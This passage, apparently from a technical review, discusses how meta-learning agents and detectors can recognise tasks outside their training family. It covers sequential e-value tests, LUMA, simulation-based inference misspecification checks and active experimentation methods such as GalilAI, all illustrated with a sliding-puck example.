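The theory fits other researchers' finding, cited by Goddard and colleagues, that transformers failed on vectors at right angles to all their training vectors. The theory doesn't explain the 120° threshold, because even a narrow cap spans the whole space. Still, the idea of a span helps distinguish two of the puck's novel tasks. If each task is a pair (θ, b), where b is the slope as before, the span of the training pucks includes (2, 0), the slick puck, but not (0.8, 0.5), a puck on the sloping track. A network that has learned a linear rule for estimating θ could handle the slick puck but have no way to represent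 a slope.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, appear to contradict the optimistic result. They trained three GPT-2 models, one on linear functions, one on quadratic functions and one on small neural networks, and tested each on all three kinds. Every model did well on new functions of its own kind. On the other kinds, its error approached that of fitting its own kind of function to the examples. For example, the model trained on linear functions behaved as though it were fitting the best straight line to a curve. When they trained a model on several kinds of function, it tended to use the one that gave the lowest error on the new task. This resembles the posterior that settles on θ = 1.5 because that is the best available match.

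The two sets of results are compatible because Goddard and colleagues changed the weights but kept the functions linear, whereas Wang and colleagues changed the form of the function. A network can learn a larger family than its designers sampled, such as all linear functions instead of only those in the cap, and then use the nearest member of that larger family when a task lies outside it. It is therefore hard to predict from the training distribution which tasks a network can handle. One network may handle the slick puck while another fails, even if both performed equally well in training.

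Language models can classify text when arbitrary words such as "foo" and "bar" replace the usual labels, which is often cited as evidence that they learn new tasks from examples. Wang and colleagues also examined this argument, using a synthetic version of the task. A model trained with enough different labels could use labels it had never seen, but it did so by finding similar examples in its input and copying their labels, so unfamiliar labels can make a task look newer than it is. When the underlying rule changed from linear to quadratic, the model failed even though the correct label was usually among the examples.

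Llama-3-8B, a pretrained language model, showed a similar pattern. Its examples paired words with labels according to a random mapping, and it had to infer the mapping to label a new word. With ten possible labels, its accuracy was close to the 10% expected from guessing. It did much better when it could copy the answer from an earlier example. A GPT-2 model trained on the mapping task learned it, so the task was solvable. Llama-3-8B is small by current standards, and newer models may do better.

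### How performance changes outside the training range

Unlike these transformers, a meta-RL agent that misjudges the task may also fail to collect the data that would correct the mistake. Ajay, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a simple case in which an agent searches for a hidden goal and returns to it once found. If each exploratory episode ends at the goal with probability d, the search takes 1/d episodes on average. The best exploration strategy for a training distribution visits each location with probability proportional to the square root of how often the goal was there in training.

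Suppose that the puck's mark was at one of five common positions in 99% of training tasks and at one of five rare positions in the other 1%. The best explorer ends about 9% of its episodes at rare positions and needs about 55 episodes, on average, to find a mark at any given one. If the mark had never been at those five positions in training, the explorer would have no reason to visit them, so it might never find a mark there, and its expected search time would be infinite.

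*Robust training* tries to prevent such failures by preparing the agent for harder or more varied tasks. *Model-based Adversarial Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) introduced an early example, AdMRL. It was motivated by a weakness in PEARL, which had been trained to make a simulated ant run at target velocities with components between −3 and 3. PEARL fell further short of the best possible performance at high speeds, even inside the training range. AdMRL repeatedly searches for the task on which its current model of the ant's movement leads to the largest loss in performance, and trains on that task next. On targets with components up to 5 in size, it lost less performance than versions that sampled their training tasks at random. But AdMRL is given the reward function for each new task, so its advantage comes from a more accurate model of how the ant moves,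 not from inferring the goal better.

Ajay and colleagues dropped that assumption in their method, DiAMetR. It trains several adaptive policies, each for a wider range of imagined tasks than the last. After deployment, it tries them out and increasingly favours those that earn the most reward. In simulated navigation and robot-arm tasks, performance still fell as the test tasks moved away from training, but more slowly than for the three standard methods it was compared with. Choosing a policy took 250 rounds of several episodes each, which is too slow for a robot that must adapt immediately. The standard methods received the same amount of extra training on the test tasks.

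More recent work still finds that agents do better on new tasks within the training range than on tasks beyond it. In *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents that learned from fixed datasets did nearly as well on test tasks with values between those used in training as on familiar tasks, but worse on tasks that required extrapolation. In a simple navigation experiment described in *Scalable Multi-Objective and Meta Reinforcement Learning via Gradient Estimation* (2025), an agent adapted easily when its training goals covered all four directions and failed when they didn't cover the test goals.

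In *Task-Aware Virtual Training*, Kim and colleagues try to widen the family by adding virtual tasks. They create codes for these tasks by mixing the codes of training tasks, and a decoder network predicts the rewards and next states that the virtual tasks would produce. The mixing weights add up to 1 but can be negative, which allows extrapolation. If the code for a puck were simply its θ, mixing the codes 1.5 and 0.5 with weights of 1.5 and −0.5 would give 2, so the agent could practise on a virtual slick puck. But mixing codes from a level track would not give it any practice with slopes.

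Errors in the imagined next states made the agent overestimate future rewards, so Kim and colleagues blended each imagined state with a real next state from training. A mixture with only 10% of the imagined state worked best. For a push of force 1, this mixture would combine an imagined slide of 2 and a real slide of 1.5 into a slide of 1.55, barely outside the family. The method doesn't dilute imagined rewards this way, so it can move further from its training data when the goal changes than when the dynamics do.

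Most of the tests fall in gaps within the training range. For example, a simulated cheetah trained at speeds below 0.5 and between 3 and 3.5, and was tested at speeds from 0.75 to 2.75. Two robot-arm tests require extrapolation, because the agent trains on goals in an inner region and must then reach goals outside it or push an object to them. The table compares success rates on these two tests with those of agents trained and tested on the whole region. RL² is a method that adapts through a network's memory.

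| Method | Reach, whole region | Reach, outside training region | Push, whole region | Push, outside training region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEARL | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| VariBAD | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| RL² | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| Task-Aware Virtual Training | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.92 |

Each column covers separately trained agents and different test goals, so the differences between columns don't measure how much any single agent deteriorated. VariBAD even did better outside its training region on the reaching task. The pushing results are clearer. RL² matched the new method when training covered the whole region, but succeeded less than half as often when it didn't, so good performance within the family did not predict which method would work well outside it.

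All of these tests vary the parameters of one skill. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) go further and test agents on behaviour that training never rewarded. Their method, MetaBFM, combines ordinary meta-RL with a policy that learns to pursue many possible objectives without being given rewards for them. It describes each state s by a list of features φ(s) and assumes that any new reward is roughly a weighted sum of them, φ(s)·z. As the agent observes rewards in the new task, it estimates the weights z by least squares, and the policy uses them to choose actions. The agent can therefore fit a reward function that was absent from training, as long as the features can approximate it.

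Agents trained to walk in 10,000 versions of a simulated two-legged body were then rewarded for walking backward, crouching, or walking while crouched. Standard meta-RL failed to follow the new rewards. MetaBFM's least-squares mode adapted to them and kept improving well beyond the two episodes per task it had in training. On ordinary walking, however, this mode was noticeably weaker than standard meta-RL. This trade-off resembles the one between narrow-cap transformers and least squares.

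New dynamics also worsened performance, though more gradually. In a separate experiment, Grigsby and colleagues had a simulated humanoid imitate recorded movements under different winds and strengths of gravity. One agent trained without these disturbances, and its tracking error rose from 117 in normal conditions to 195 under disturbances outside the range that the other agents had trained on. For an agent trained on varied conditions, the error rose from 133 within that range to 152 outside it. Adding a network that estimates the current dynamics lowered these errors to 122 and 146. Most of the reduction in error outside the range therefore came from varied training.

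On a benchmark of robot-arm skills, MetaBFM learned 45 training tasks about as well as standard meta-RL but failed on all five held-out skills in both modes. It did adapt when the new objective was only to move to a hidden position that it could reach while exploring. Even when one of its modes would work, someone has to choose between them, which requires either knowing that the task is new or having enough episodes to try both. A narrow posterior over familiar tasks doesn't help with that choice.

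## How can an agent test whether any known task explains its data?

To notice a new task, the agent has to test whether any familiar task fits the data. Statisticians call this a test of a *composite hypothesis*, one that allows many probability distributions rather than one. For the puck, the *null hypothesis* is that some constant θ between 0.5 and 1.5 produced the slides. Rejecting it means concluding that no θ in that interval did, but does not identify the new task. In the calculations below, the agent always pushes with force 1 and knows that the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, unless stated otherwise.

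### Averaging over the family

The prior predictive probability p(D), the denominator of Bayes' rule, is a natural first score. A low value means the family as a whole predicted the data poorly.

No single threshold for low density suits both short and long episodes, because with this much noise the typical density of a sequence of slides roughly halves with every push. A designer can instead set the threshold by simulating ten pushes for each of many training pucks, computing the density of each puck's average slide, and choosing the value that 1% of the pucks fall below.

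However, that 1% is an average over the family. The false alarm rate is about 7% for the slickest pucks in the family, those with θ = 1.5, and almost zero for pucks in the middle of the interval. A composite test must meet a stricter standard, keeping the false alarm rate below 1% for every θ in the family.

### Comparing with the best-fitting member

One way to meet that standard is to judge the family by whichever member fits the data best. The *likelihood ratio* does this:

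Λ = max over all θ of p(D | θ) / max over θ in the family of p(D | θ).

If ten pushes give an average slide of 2, the numerator uses θ = 2 and the denominator uses θ = 1.5. The ratio is then e⁵, or about 148. The probabilities of independent slides multiply, so it is easier to add their natural logarithms, which are measured in *nats*. These ten pushes give 5 nats of evidence against the family.

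The ratio also avoids the problem that Le Lan and Dinh found with density thresholds. Recording the slides in other units multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, which cancels.

The agent still has to decide how large Λ must be before it calls the task novel. In well-behaved models, 2 log Λ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution when the null hypothesis is true, and textbooks take the threshold from that distribution. Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan point out in *Universal Inference* (2019) that the approximation fails in many other models, such as when testing whether data come from one Gaussian or a mixture of two. The agent also wants to check for novelty after every push, which raises the chance of a false alarm. A threshold that gives a 1% chance when the agent checks only after the tenth push gives a higher chance if it also checks after each of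 the first nine. If the agent kept checking forever with that threshold, it would be certain to raise a false alarm on a puck with θ = 1.5.

### Evidence that stays valid at every step

A newer approach replaces the textbook's threshold with a quantity that the agent can monitor continuously. An *e-variable* is a nonnegative number, computed from the data, whose average is at most 1 under every distribution in the null hypothesis. By Markov's inequality, if the null hypothesis is true, an e-variable reaches 100 with probability at most 1/100. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) applies this approach to control systems.

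It helps to think of a gambler who starts with one coin and bets against the family. If some θ in the family is true, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the gambler is unlikely ever to hold 100 coins. Suppose the gambler suspects in advance that θ = 2. Each slide y then multiplies the stake by

p(y | θ = 2) / p(y | θ = 1.5) = exp(2y − 3.5).

The average of this factor is 1 when θ = 1.5 and less for every stickier puck (0.37 when θ = 1), so the bet is valid against the whole family. The running product is an *e-process*, meaning its average is at most 1 whenever the agent decides to stop. Ville's inequality, which extends Markov's to the entire sequence, shows that the probability of the product *ever* reaching 1/α is at most α. Raising an alarm when the product reaches 100 therefore gives a false alarm rate of at most 1%, however long the agent keeps pushing.

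Normally nobody knows the new θ in advance. Universal inference, the method of Wasserman and colleagues, estimates it as the data arrive:

M_t = ∏ p(yᵢ | θ̂ᵢ₋₁) / max over θ in the family of ∏ p(yᵢ | θ).

Here θ̂ᵢ₋₁ is any estimate that uses only the slides before the i-th, and it may lie outside the family. Only the denominator benefits from hindsight, because it uses the family member that fits the observed slides best, while the numerator uses predictions made before each slide is observed.

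If the denominator used the true θ, each new slide would leave the expected ratio unchanged, as in the gambler's fair bet. The best-fitting member makes the data at least as probable as the true one does, so using it instead cannot raise the ratio. Ville's inequality therefore applies, and the agent can raise the alarm when M_t first exceeds 1/α. The method also works when the force varies, since it requires only the probability of each slide given the force and the history.

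This guarantee makes the test less able to detect real novelty. Wasserman and colleagues tried their basic test on 200 data points from a mixture of two Gaussians, with a permitted false alarm rate of 10%. The actual rate was close to zero, so the test was stricter than necessary. It also detected the mixture less often than a bootstrap test, which simulates new data from the fitted null model but has no such guarantee. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) reports that the ordinary likelihood ratio test was the most powerful of seven tests on another problem. Versions of universal inference that replace Markov's inequality with sharper inequalities recovered some of the lost power.

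### How long detection takes

The slick puck's expected slide is 2, which is one standard deviation of the noise above the 1.5 expected for the nearest family member. A push with slide y therefore gives 2y − 3.5 nats of evidence against that member, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. On 31% of pushes the evidence favors the family member instead, so one push is not enough. For a false alarm rate of 1%, the agent needs ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats, which takes about nine pushes at an average of 0.5 nats each.

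No valid test can be faster on average. Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, prove that any test with a false alarm rate of α that is sure to detect the new distribution Q eventually has an average delay of at least

log(1/α) / KL_inf(Q, family),

where KL_inf is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from Q to any member of the family. For a puck with θ above 1.5 and unit pushes, KL_inf is 2(θ − 1.5)² nats. The table applies the bound to several pucks.

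| New task | Evidence per push (nats) | Minimum average delay at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| θ = 2.5 | 2 | 2.3 pushes |
| θ = 2 | 0.5 | 9.2 pushes |
| θ = 1.75 | 0.125 | 37 pushes |
| θ = 1.6 | 0.02 | 230 pushes |
| θ jumps between 0.5 and 1.5 at every push | 0.023 | about 200 pushes |
| θ = 0.8 on the sloping track | 0 | No test works with unit pushes |

The gambler who correctly guesses θ = 2 needs about 11 pushes on average, slightly more than the bound, because the last push usually takes the total past 4.6 nats. If the agent has to estimate θ by averaging the earlier slides, its first few predictions are poor, and the expected evidence reaches 4.6 nats after about 13 pushes. Lowering the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% adds only 4.6 pushes to the bound. The simple alarm at a distance of 2 was faster only because it allowed far more false alarms.

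Halving the distance to the nearest member of the family quadruples the minimum delay. Agrawal and colleagues show that, as the distance shrinks, a test built to catch every puck beyond the family's edge takes somewhat longer than this minimum.

The last row of the table is an instance of a general result. Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Power-one sequential tests for $\mathcal{P}$ against $\mathcal{P}^c$*, prove that if members of the family come arbitrarily close to the new distribution, a test with a false alarm rate of α detects it with probability at most α, even with unlimited data. Conversely, they prove that if the family is compact (roughly, if it includes its own edges and doesn't stretch off to infinity), a single test will eventually detect every distribution outside it. The interval from 0.5 to 1.5 is compact, so one test can cover slick pucks, sticky pucks and the puck whose θ keeps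 jumping, without a list of possible faults. Both papers assume independent observations from one fixed distribution. Repeated unit pushes satisfy this, but most agents' data don't, because each state depends on the one before.

### Learning the family with LUMA

The equation y = θa + noise gives all the likelihoods for the puck. In most applications nobody can write down such an equation, so a network has to learn the family of tasks from examples. In *Tractable Uncertainty-Aware Meta-Learning*, Park, Almecija and colleagues (2026) do this for regression with a method called LUMA. Each task is a function, and the learner sees a few of its points.

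LUMA represents the family as a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions under which the outputs at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. To build one, Park and colleagues approximate a neural network as a linear function of its weights near a learned starting point, and place a Gaussian prior with mean μ and covariance Σ on the changes to those weights. If J is the matrix of the network's derivatives with respect to its weights at the inputs X, the outputs of a task follow

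Y | X ~ N(Jμ, JΣJᵀ + σ²I),

where σ² is the variance of the noise and I is the identity matrix. Training adjusts the starting point and the prior to make the data from the training tasks as probable as possible. For a new task, the score is the negative logarithm of the probability of its points under this distribution. LUMA's score is thus a learned version of the prior predictive probability.

The puck example shows what the covariance term contributes. Suppose θ has a Gaussian prior with mean 1 and variance 1/12, the same variance as the uniform prior. Two slides of one puck then have a covariance of 1/12 because they share θ. A slide of 0 is as probable as a slide of 2, but the pair (0, 2) is about five times less probable than the pair (2, 2). Scoring the slides jointly therefore detects that a single θ cannot easily explain both 0 and 2, which scoring each slide separately would miss.

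When the training tasks fall into several distinct groups, LUMA uses a mixture of Gaussian processes, one per group. Park and colleagues tested it on three kinds of curve:

- sines, A sin(x + φ) + 1, with A from 0.1 to 5 and φ from 0 to π
- lines, ax, with a from −1 to 1
- quadratics, a(x − φ)² + 0.5, with a from −0.2 to 0.2 and φ from −2 to 2

In the *unimodal* setting, only the sines were training tasks, and the lines and quadratics were new. In the *multimodal* setting, the sines and lines were training tasks, and only the quadratics were new. The detectors saw 5 or 10 noisy points from each curve. The table gives the AUROC for 5 points and for 10.

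| Method | Unimodal, 5 / 10 points | Multimodal, 5 / 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| PLATIPUS | 0.82 / 0.94 | 0.67 / 0.84 |
| BaMAML | 0.67 / 0.85 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Conditional neural process | 0.999 / 1.000 | 0.51 / 0.51 |
| Transformer neural process | 0.996 / 1.000 | 0.52 / 0.53 |
| Deep Kernel Transfer (DKT) | 0.25 / 0.47 | 0.20 / 0.42 |
| LUMA | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.994 / 1.000 |

PLATIPUS and BaMAML adapt a network by gradient descent and estimate their uncertainty by sampling. The neural processes are networks that read the example points and output predictions with uncertainties. They recognized new kinds of task almost perfectly when the family contained only sines, but did no better than guessing when it also contained lines. Park and colleagues attribute this to an encoder that compresses all the points into one code, which makes a new kind of task hard to tell from a second familiar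 kind. That explanation fits the transformer version less well, since its attention can relate individual points to each other. The experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

DKT did worse than guessing, so it usually rated the new curves as more familiar than the training curves. Its uncertainty depends on how far an input lies from the example inputs in a learned feature space, so it measures a form of input novelty. Reversing its score would raise the AUROC from 0.20 to 0.80 in the multimodal setting with five points, but a designer with no examples of novel tasks wouldn't know to do that.

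The tasks are very small, with one input and one output each, and the network has two hidden layers of 40 neurons. The three kinds of curve also have different fixed vertical offsets, which a detector could also use to tell them apart. All the new curves differ in form from the training curves, so the experiment resembles the sloping track more than the slick puck. The counterpart of the slick puck would be a sine with an amplitude of 6. Park and colleagues also applied LUMA to a vision problem, predicting the orientation of objects in images, but they tested detection only on the curves. None of these experiments involved actions or rewards.

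*Meta-Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Density Estimation in Latent Space* (Iwata and Kumagai, 2022) uses similar terminology for a different problem. It also trains a detector on many tasks, but the detector identifies images of unfamiliar classes within a new task, after seeing a few labelled examples of the familiar classes. The method assumes that the task itself is legitimate.

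### The same question in control theory

Control engineers have long studied how to test whether a model could have produced a set of measurements, a problem they call *model invalidation*. *Guaranteed Model-Based Fault Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) considers systems that switch between several simple rules of motion, as a heating system switches between on and off. It defines a model's behaviour as the set of all input-output trajectories compatible with it, and a fault detector checks whether the observed trajectory belongs to this set. *Guaranteed Fault Detection and Isolation for Switched Affine Models* (2017) performs this check with an optimisation program that searches for states, inputs and noise values that would reproduce the data. If none exist, the data invalidate the model.

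This check uses hard limits on the noise instead of probabilities. Suppose the puck's noise could never exceed 1 unit in either direction. A slide of 0 would then imply θ ≤ 1, and a slide of 2.2 would imply θ ≥ 1.2. Each slide is possible for some training puck, but no constant θ allows both, so an agent that saw both could detect a puck whose θ jumps.

If the noise limit is correct, the detector never raises a false alarm. It would detect the slick puck on its first slide beyond 2.5, which takes seven pushes on average if the noise is a Gaussian cut off at the limit. But if the Gaussian has no cutoff, a puck from the family with θ = 1.5 slides beyond 2.5 on 2.3% of pushes, and each time the detector wrongly rules out the whole family.

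Engineers also study *T-detectability*, a worst-case version of detection delay that concerns how many steps it takes before a given fault must produce an abnormal trajectory. For the slick puck under unit pushes, no number of steps guarantees an abnormal trajectory, because noise could keep every slide below 2.5.

### The same question in scientific simulation

Scientists face a version of this problem when they fit simulators to real measurements. In *simulation-based inference*, they draw parameters from a prior, run the simulator with each draw, and train a network to estimate the parameters from the output. The network corresponds to a meta-RL agent's task encoder, and the simulator's parameters correspond to θ. *Mitigating Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference for Galaxy Clustering* (2025) calls a simulator *misspecified* if no parameter value reproduces the true distribution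 of the data, the same condition that makes a task out-of-family.

Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, found that posteriors from misspecified simulators can look legitimate, so checks based on the posterior are unreliable. In one experiment, a simulator of human reaction times left out the occasional slow responses when people's minds wander. The network's posterior differed considerably from that of a standard sampling method, although the two nearly matched when the simulator was correct. *BayesFlow 2* (2026) explains that a properly working sampling method returns the exact posterior for the assumed model, even if the model is wrong, whereas a network can drift towards something that reflects its training data and architecture. Disagreement between the two can therefore serve as a warning.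 They would disagree about the slick puck if the network simply averaged the slides, since the exact posterior stays below 1.5.

Schmitt and colleagues' own detector uses the network's internal summary of the data. Training pushes the summaries of simulated data towards a known distribution, such as a Gaussian. At test time, the detector measures how far the summaries of real data are from that distribution, so it needs no examples of misspecified data.

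In their practical guide, *Simulation-Based Inference*, Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025) recommend some simpler checks. Before training the main network, a scientist can check whether the real data fall within the range of the simulated data, or fit a density model to the simulations and check whether it gives the real data an exceptionally low likelihood. After training, a *posterior predictive check* draws parameters from the posterior, runs the simulator again and compares the results with the observations. After ten pushes of the slick puck, the exact posterior predicts an average slide of about 1.46 for ten more, with a standard deviation of 0.16. The observed average of 2 is more than three standard deviations away, which is a reason for suspicion even though the posterior is narrow. But a network that extrapolated to θ = 2 would pass this check, since a simulated puck with θ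 = 2 slides just like the real one, so the scientist also has to check that the estimate lies inside the family.

Another strategy is to list ways the simulator could be wrong. Anau Montel, Alvey and Weniger (2024), in *Tests for model misspecification in simulation-based inference*, add many kinds of distortion to a simulator and train networks to estimate a likelihood ratio for each. Running many tests raises the chance of a false alarm, to 18% for 20 independent tests at 1% each. They correct for this by simulating the distribution of the most extreme result when the data come from the undistorted simulator. They demonstrate the method on real data from the gravitational-wave event GW150914. However, their null hypothesis averages over the simulator's parameters, so the false-alarm rate holds on average across the family and may be higher for members near its edge.

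### Flexible families and wrong likelihoods

Data is weaker evidence against a family of tasks that can explain more. Suppose that training also varied the standard deviation of the noise, from 0.5 to 1. The slick puck now resembles a noisier puck with θ = 1.5, and the minimum average delay rises from 9.2 pushes to 13. The effect is much larger for the puck whose θ jumps at every push. With unit pushes, its slides look almost exactly like those of an ordinary puck with a noise level of 0.58, and the minimum delay rises from about 200 pushes to tens of thousands. Varied training makes an agent more robust, but it can also make structural changes harder to detect with this kind of test.

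Another weakness is that the guarantees assume correct likelihoods, while a trained agent has to learn them. Suppose the agent believes the noise has a standard deviation of 0.4 when it is actually 0.5. Ordinary long slides then look like stronger evidence than they are, and the guaranteed limit on false alarms for the bet on θ = 2 rises from 1% to about 5%. The errors can be worse for data such as images. Iwata and Kumagai note that normal data can have low likelihoods in very high dimensions, so they estimate densities in a learned space with fewer dimensions.

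Small errors in the family's learned boundary also matter over long periods. Suppose the agent has learned that θ goes up to 1.45 instead of 1.5. A test that eventually detects everything outside the learned family will then flag a puck with θ = 1.5, which does belong to the true family, though this takes over 900 pushes on average. *Mitigating Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference for Galaxy Clustering* notes that realistic simulators are always misspecified to some degree, so such a test would reject all of them if it ran long enough.

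The remedy is to add a tolerance to the null hypothesis, so that the agent tests for a difference that matters instead of any difference. Ram and Ramdas show that their results extend to several kinds of enlarged family, which include every distribution within a fixed distance of a given one. For the puck, a designer could move the edge from 1.5 to 1.6. The slick puck would then provide 0.32 nats per push instead of 0.5, and the minimum average delay would rise from 9.2 to 14 pushes.

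## When must an agent experiment to find out?

The nine-push delay for the slick puck depended on the force of the pushes. With force a, the slick puck slides 2a on average, and the slickest puck in the family slides 1.5a. The gap of 0.5a grows with force while the noise stays the same, so each push provides 0.5a² nats of evidence against the family. At force 0.2 that is 0.02 nats, and the minimum average delay at a 1% false alarm rate rises to about 230 pushes. If the agent never pushes, it learns nothing about θ, however long it waits.

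Shekhar (2025), in *Optimal Anytime-Valid Tests for Composite Nulls*, proves that a form of universal inference already achieves the minimum delay when observations can take only finitely many values. The agent therefore has to act differently to find out sooner, since a better statistic wouldn't reduce the delay.

The agent doesn't always need to push harder to find out, though. At force 1 or 2, a puck with θ = 0.8 on the sloping track slides as far as some training puck would, but it drifts when the agent leaves it alone.

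| Force | Slick puck: nats per step | Slick puck: minimum average delay | Sloping track: nats per step | Sloping track: minimum average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Never detected | 0.5 | 9.2 steps |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 230 steps | 0.26 | 18 steps |
| 1 | 0.5 | 9.2 steps | 0 | Never detected |
| 2 | 2 | 2.3 steps | 0 | Never detected |
| Alternating 1 and −1 | 0.5 | 9.2 steps | 0.5 | 9.2 steps |

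Alternating pushes reveal the slope because no single value of θ would make a puck move 1.3 units forward but only 0.3 units back. If the agent can't use forces above 1, no other plan is faster for either puck.

The statistician Herman Chernoff developed a general theory of such choices. As *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) restates it, the value of the best plan is the value of a zero-sum game. The experimenter chooses a mix of experiments, and an opponent chooses the rival hypothesis that this mix separates least well from the truth. *Active Hypothesis Testing for Correlated Combinatorial Anomaly Detection* (2026) writes the best action c as

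arg max over c of min over S′ ≠ S* of D(H_S* ‖ H_S′ | c),

where S* is the true hypothesis, S′ is a rival, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions under action c. The formula needs a list of hypotheses, and a new task may not be on anyone's list. Varied actions are a reasonable hedge.

In a larger environment, the agent may also have to travel to a place where the tasks differ. Duan, Savas and colleagues (2021), in *On the Detection of Markov Decision Processes*, study this for two known MDPs. They call a state-action pair *informative* if the two MDPs give different but overlapping distributions of next states, and *revealing* if the distributions don't overlap, so one try identifies the MDP. A policy is certain to identify the right MDP in the long run only if, with probability 1, the agent either sees a transition that just one of the MDPs allows or tries informative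 pairs infinitely often. Whether such a policy exists can depend on the starting state. With more than two candidates, the policies that separate each pair of MDPs may also conflict, for instance if one of them takes the agent somewhere it can't return from.

In an extreme case from OOD-RL-Bench, Mittag and colleagues enlarge the change in state by a constant factor, but only on steps where the agent takes one particular action. An agent that never takes this action will never encounter this fault.

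### How GalilAI chooses its experiments

Sontakke and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that has learned to land an aircraft in many crosswinds. When an engine fails, the agent infers a strong crosswind, the only kind of explanation it learned in training, and increases the fuel flow to the engines, which could be disastrous. An experienced pilot might instead yaw the aircraft from side to side, notice that it responds poorly, and suspect the engine.

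Their method, GalilAI, tries to automate the pilot's experiment in four steps:

1. An encoder infers a code for the new environment, as in the meta-RL agents described earlier.
2. The agent collects the training environments whose codes lie within a distance ε of this one. They form the *belief set*, which contains the best familiar explanations.
3. It searches for a sequence of actions that splits the belief set and the new environment into two well-separated clusters of trajectories.
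4. If the new environment ends up alone in its cluster, the agent declares it out-of-task.

The search in step 3 maximises the smallest distance between trajectories in different clusters, minus the largest distance within each cluster. Without noise, the puck on the sloping track looks like a puck with θ = 1.3 after a few pushes of force 1, so the belief set might contain training pucks with θ from 1.25 to 1.35. Another forward push leaves the new puck in the middle of the group. A backward push moves the training pucks by 1.25 to 1.35 units and the new one by only 0.3, which puts the new puck in a cluster of its own. The gap between the clusters is 0.95 and the spread of the training pucks is 0.1, so the score is 0.85.

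The procedure doesn't quite match the definition of novelty that Sontakke and colleagues give. They count the slick puck as in-task because training varied its θ. But if the encoder's estimate stops at 1.5, the belief set contains pucks with θ just below 1.5, and a forward push distinguishes the slick puck from all of them, so GalilAI would raise an alarm. This seems the better outcome, since the agent has never learned to control such a puck.

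### What GalilAI detected

Sontakke and colleagues tested GalilAI in two robot simulators. In CausalWorld, a robot with three fingers handles a block. In MuJoCo, a simulated cheetah, hopper and walker learn to move. In each experiment, training varied one factor and held another constant, and the test changed the constant one. For every pair of values, they ran the method with ten random seeds and counted the alarms. A perfect detector would raise no alarms when the factor held constant in training kept its value, and ten whenever it changed.

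| Simulator | Varied in training | Constant in training, changed at test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalWorld | Block's mass | Frequency of perception | Every change detected, no false alarms |
| CausalWorld | Block's mass or size | Motor damping, or block's mass | No false alarms, but missed changes near the training value |
| MuJoCo | Body mass | Wind | Relatively easy, with the highest accuracy for the cheetah |
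| MuJoCo | Friction | Body mass | Accurate for large changes, but poor at 0.8 and 1.2 times the normal mass for the cheetah and hopper |
| MuJoCo | Body mass | Gravity | Hardest, with limited success near the normal value of 9.8 |

Some of the experiments the search found make physical sense. To test gravity, an agent let itself fall, because the acceleration of a falling body doesn't depend on its mass. To test its own mass, an agent did headstands, which avoided horizontal movement and so kept friction from affecting the result. To test wind, an agent used its body as a sail.

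The misses near the training values are consistent with the puck calculation, in which halving the distance to the family quadruples the delay. They are also the least worrying misses, since an agent can often tolerate a small change. But with only ten runs per cell, the false alarm rate is uncertain. A detector with a 10% false alarm rate has a 35% chance of raising none in ten runs. GalilAI raised no false alarms at several values of the varied factor, which makes a rate that high less likely, but it has no built-in guarantee like those of the sequential tests.

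As a baseline, Sontakke and colleagues trained ensembles of probabilistic neural networks to predict the next state from the current state and action. They fitted one model in a training environment and another in the new one, and raised an alarm if the models' predictions diverged by more than a threshold. The baseline either missed many changes or raised many false alarms, and GalilAI clearly outperformed it. But the methods also use different decision rules, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage came from experimenting.

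GalilAI (2021) appears to have no direct successor that uses experiments to test for novelty relative to a trained agent's whole family of tasks. The closest recent work is AutumnBench, a set of 43 small grid worlds that Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*. In its change-detection task, an agent first explores a world without rewards and can reset it at will. It then acts in a version where one rule changes partway through, and must report when the change happened. AutumnBench measures novelty relative to a single world rather than a family of tasks, but the agent still has to choose actions that expose the change.

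People outperformed all five language models that Warrier and colleagues tested, in every world and on every type of task. Resets and deliberate inaction each made up about 12.5% of the different actions that people tried, but together they made up less than 7% for every model. Claude 4 Sonnet never reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. People also tended to repeat similar actions after a reset, as an experimenter would to check a hypothesis. The study didn't establish that the resets caused the better scores. The human score was also the 80th percentile of 20 attempts per problem, while each model had one attempt. The models date from 2025, so current ones may experiment much better.

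### Excitation and fault diagnosis in control engineering

Control engineers call an input *persistently exciting* if it varies enough to identify the system, meaning that it provides information about every unknown parameter over every time window of some fixed length. *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (Naveed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) also uses a weaker condition, *finite excitation*, which requires this only once, over the stored data.

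For a puck with unknown θ and slope b, each push of force a contributes a matrix with rows (a², a) and (a, 1), and the data are exciting if the smallest eigenvalue of the sum is above zero. After n pushes of force 1, the eigenvalues are 2n and 0, so some combination of θ and b remains unknown. After n pushes that alternate between 1 and −1, both eigenvalues are n. Finite excitation is enough to identify θ and b if they never change. An agent that also has to notice later changes needs persistent excitation, because earlier experiments don't reveal that the track has since begun to slope.

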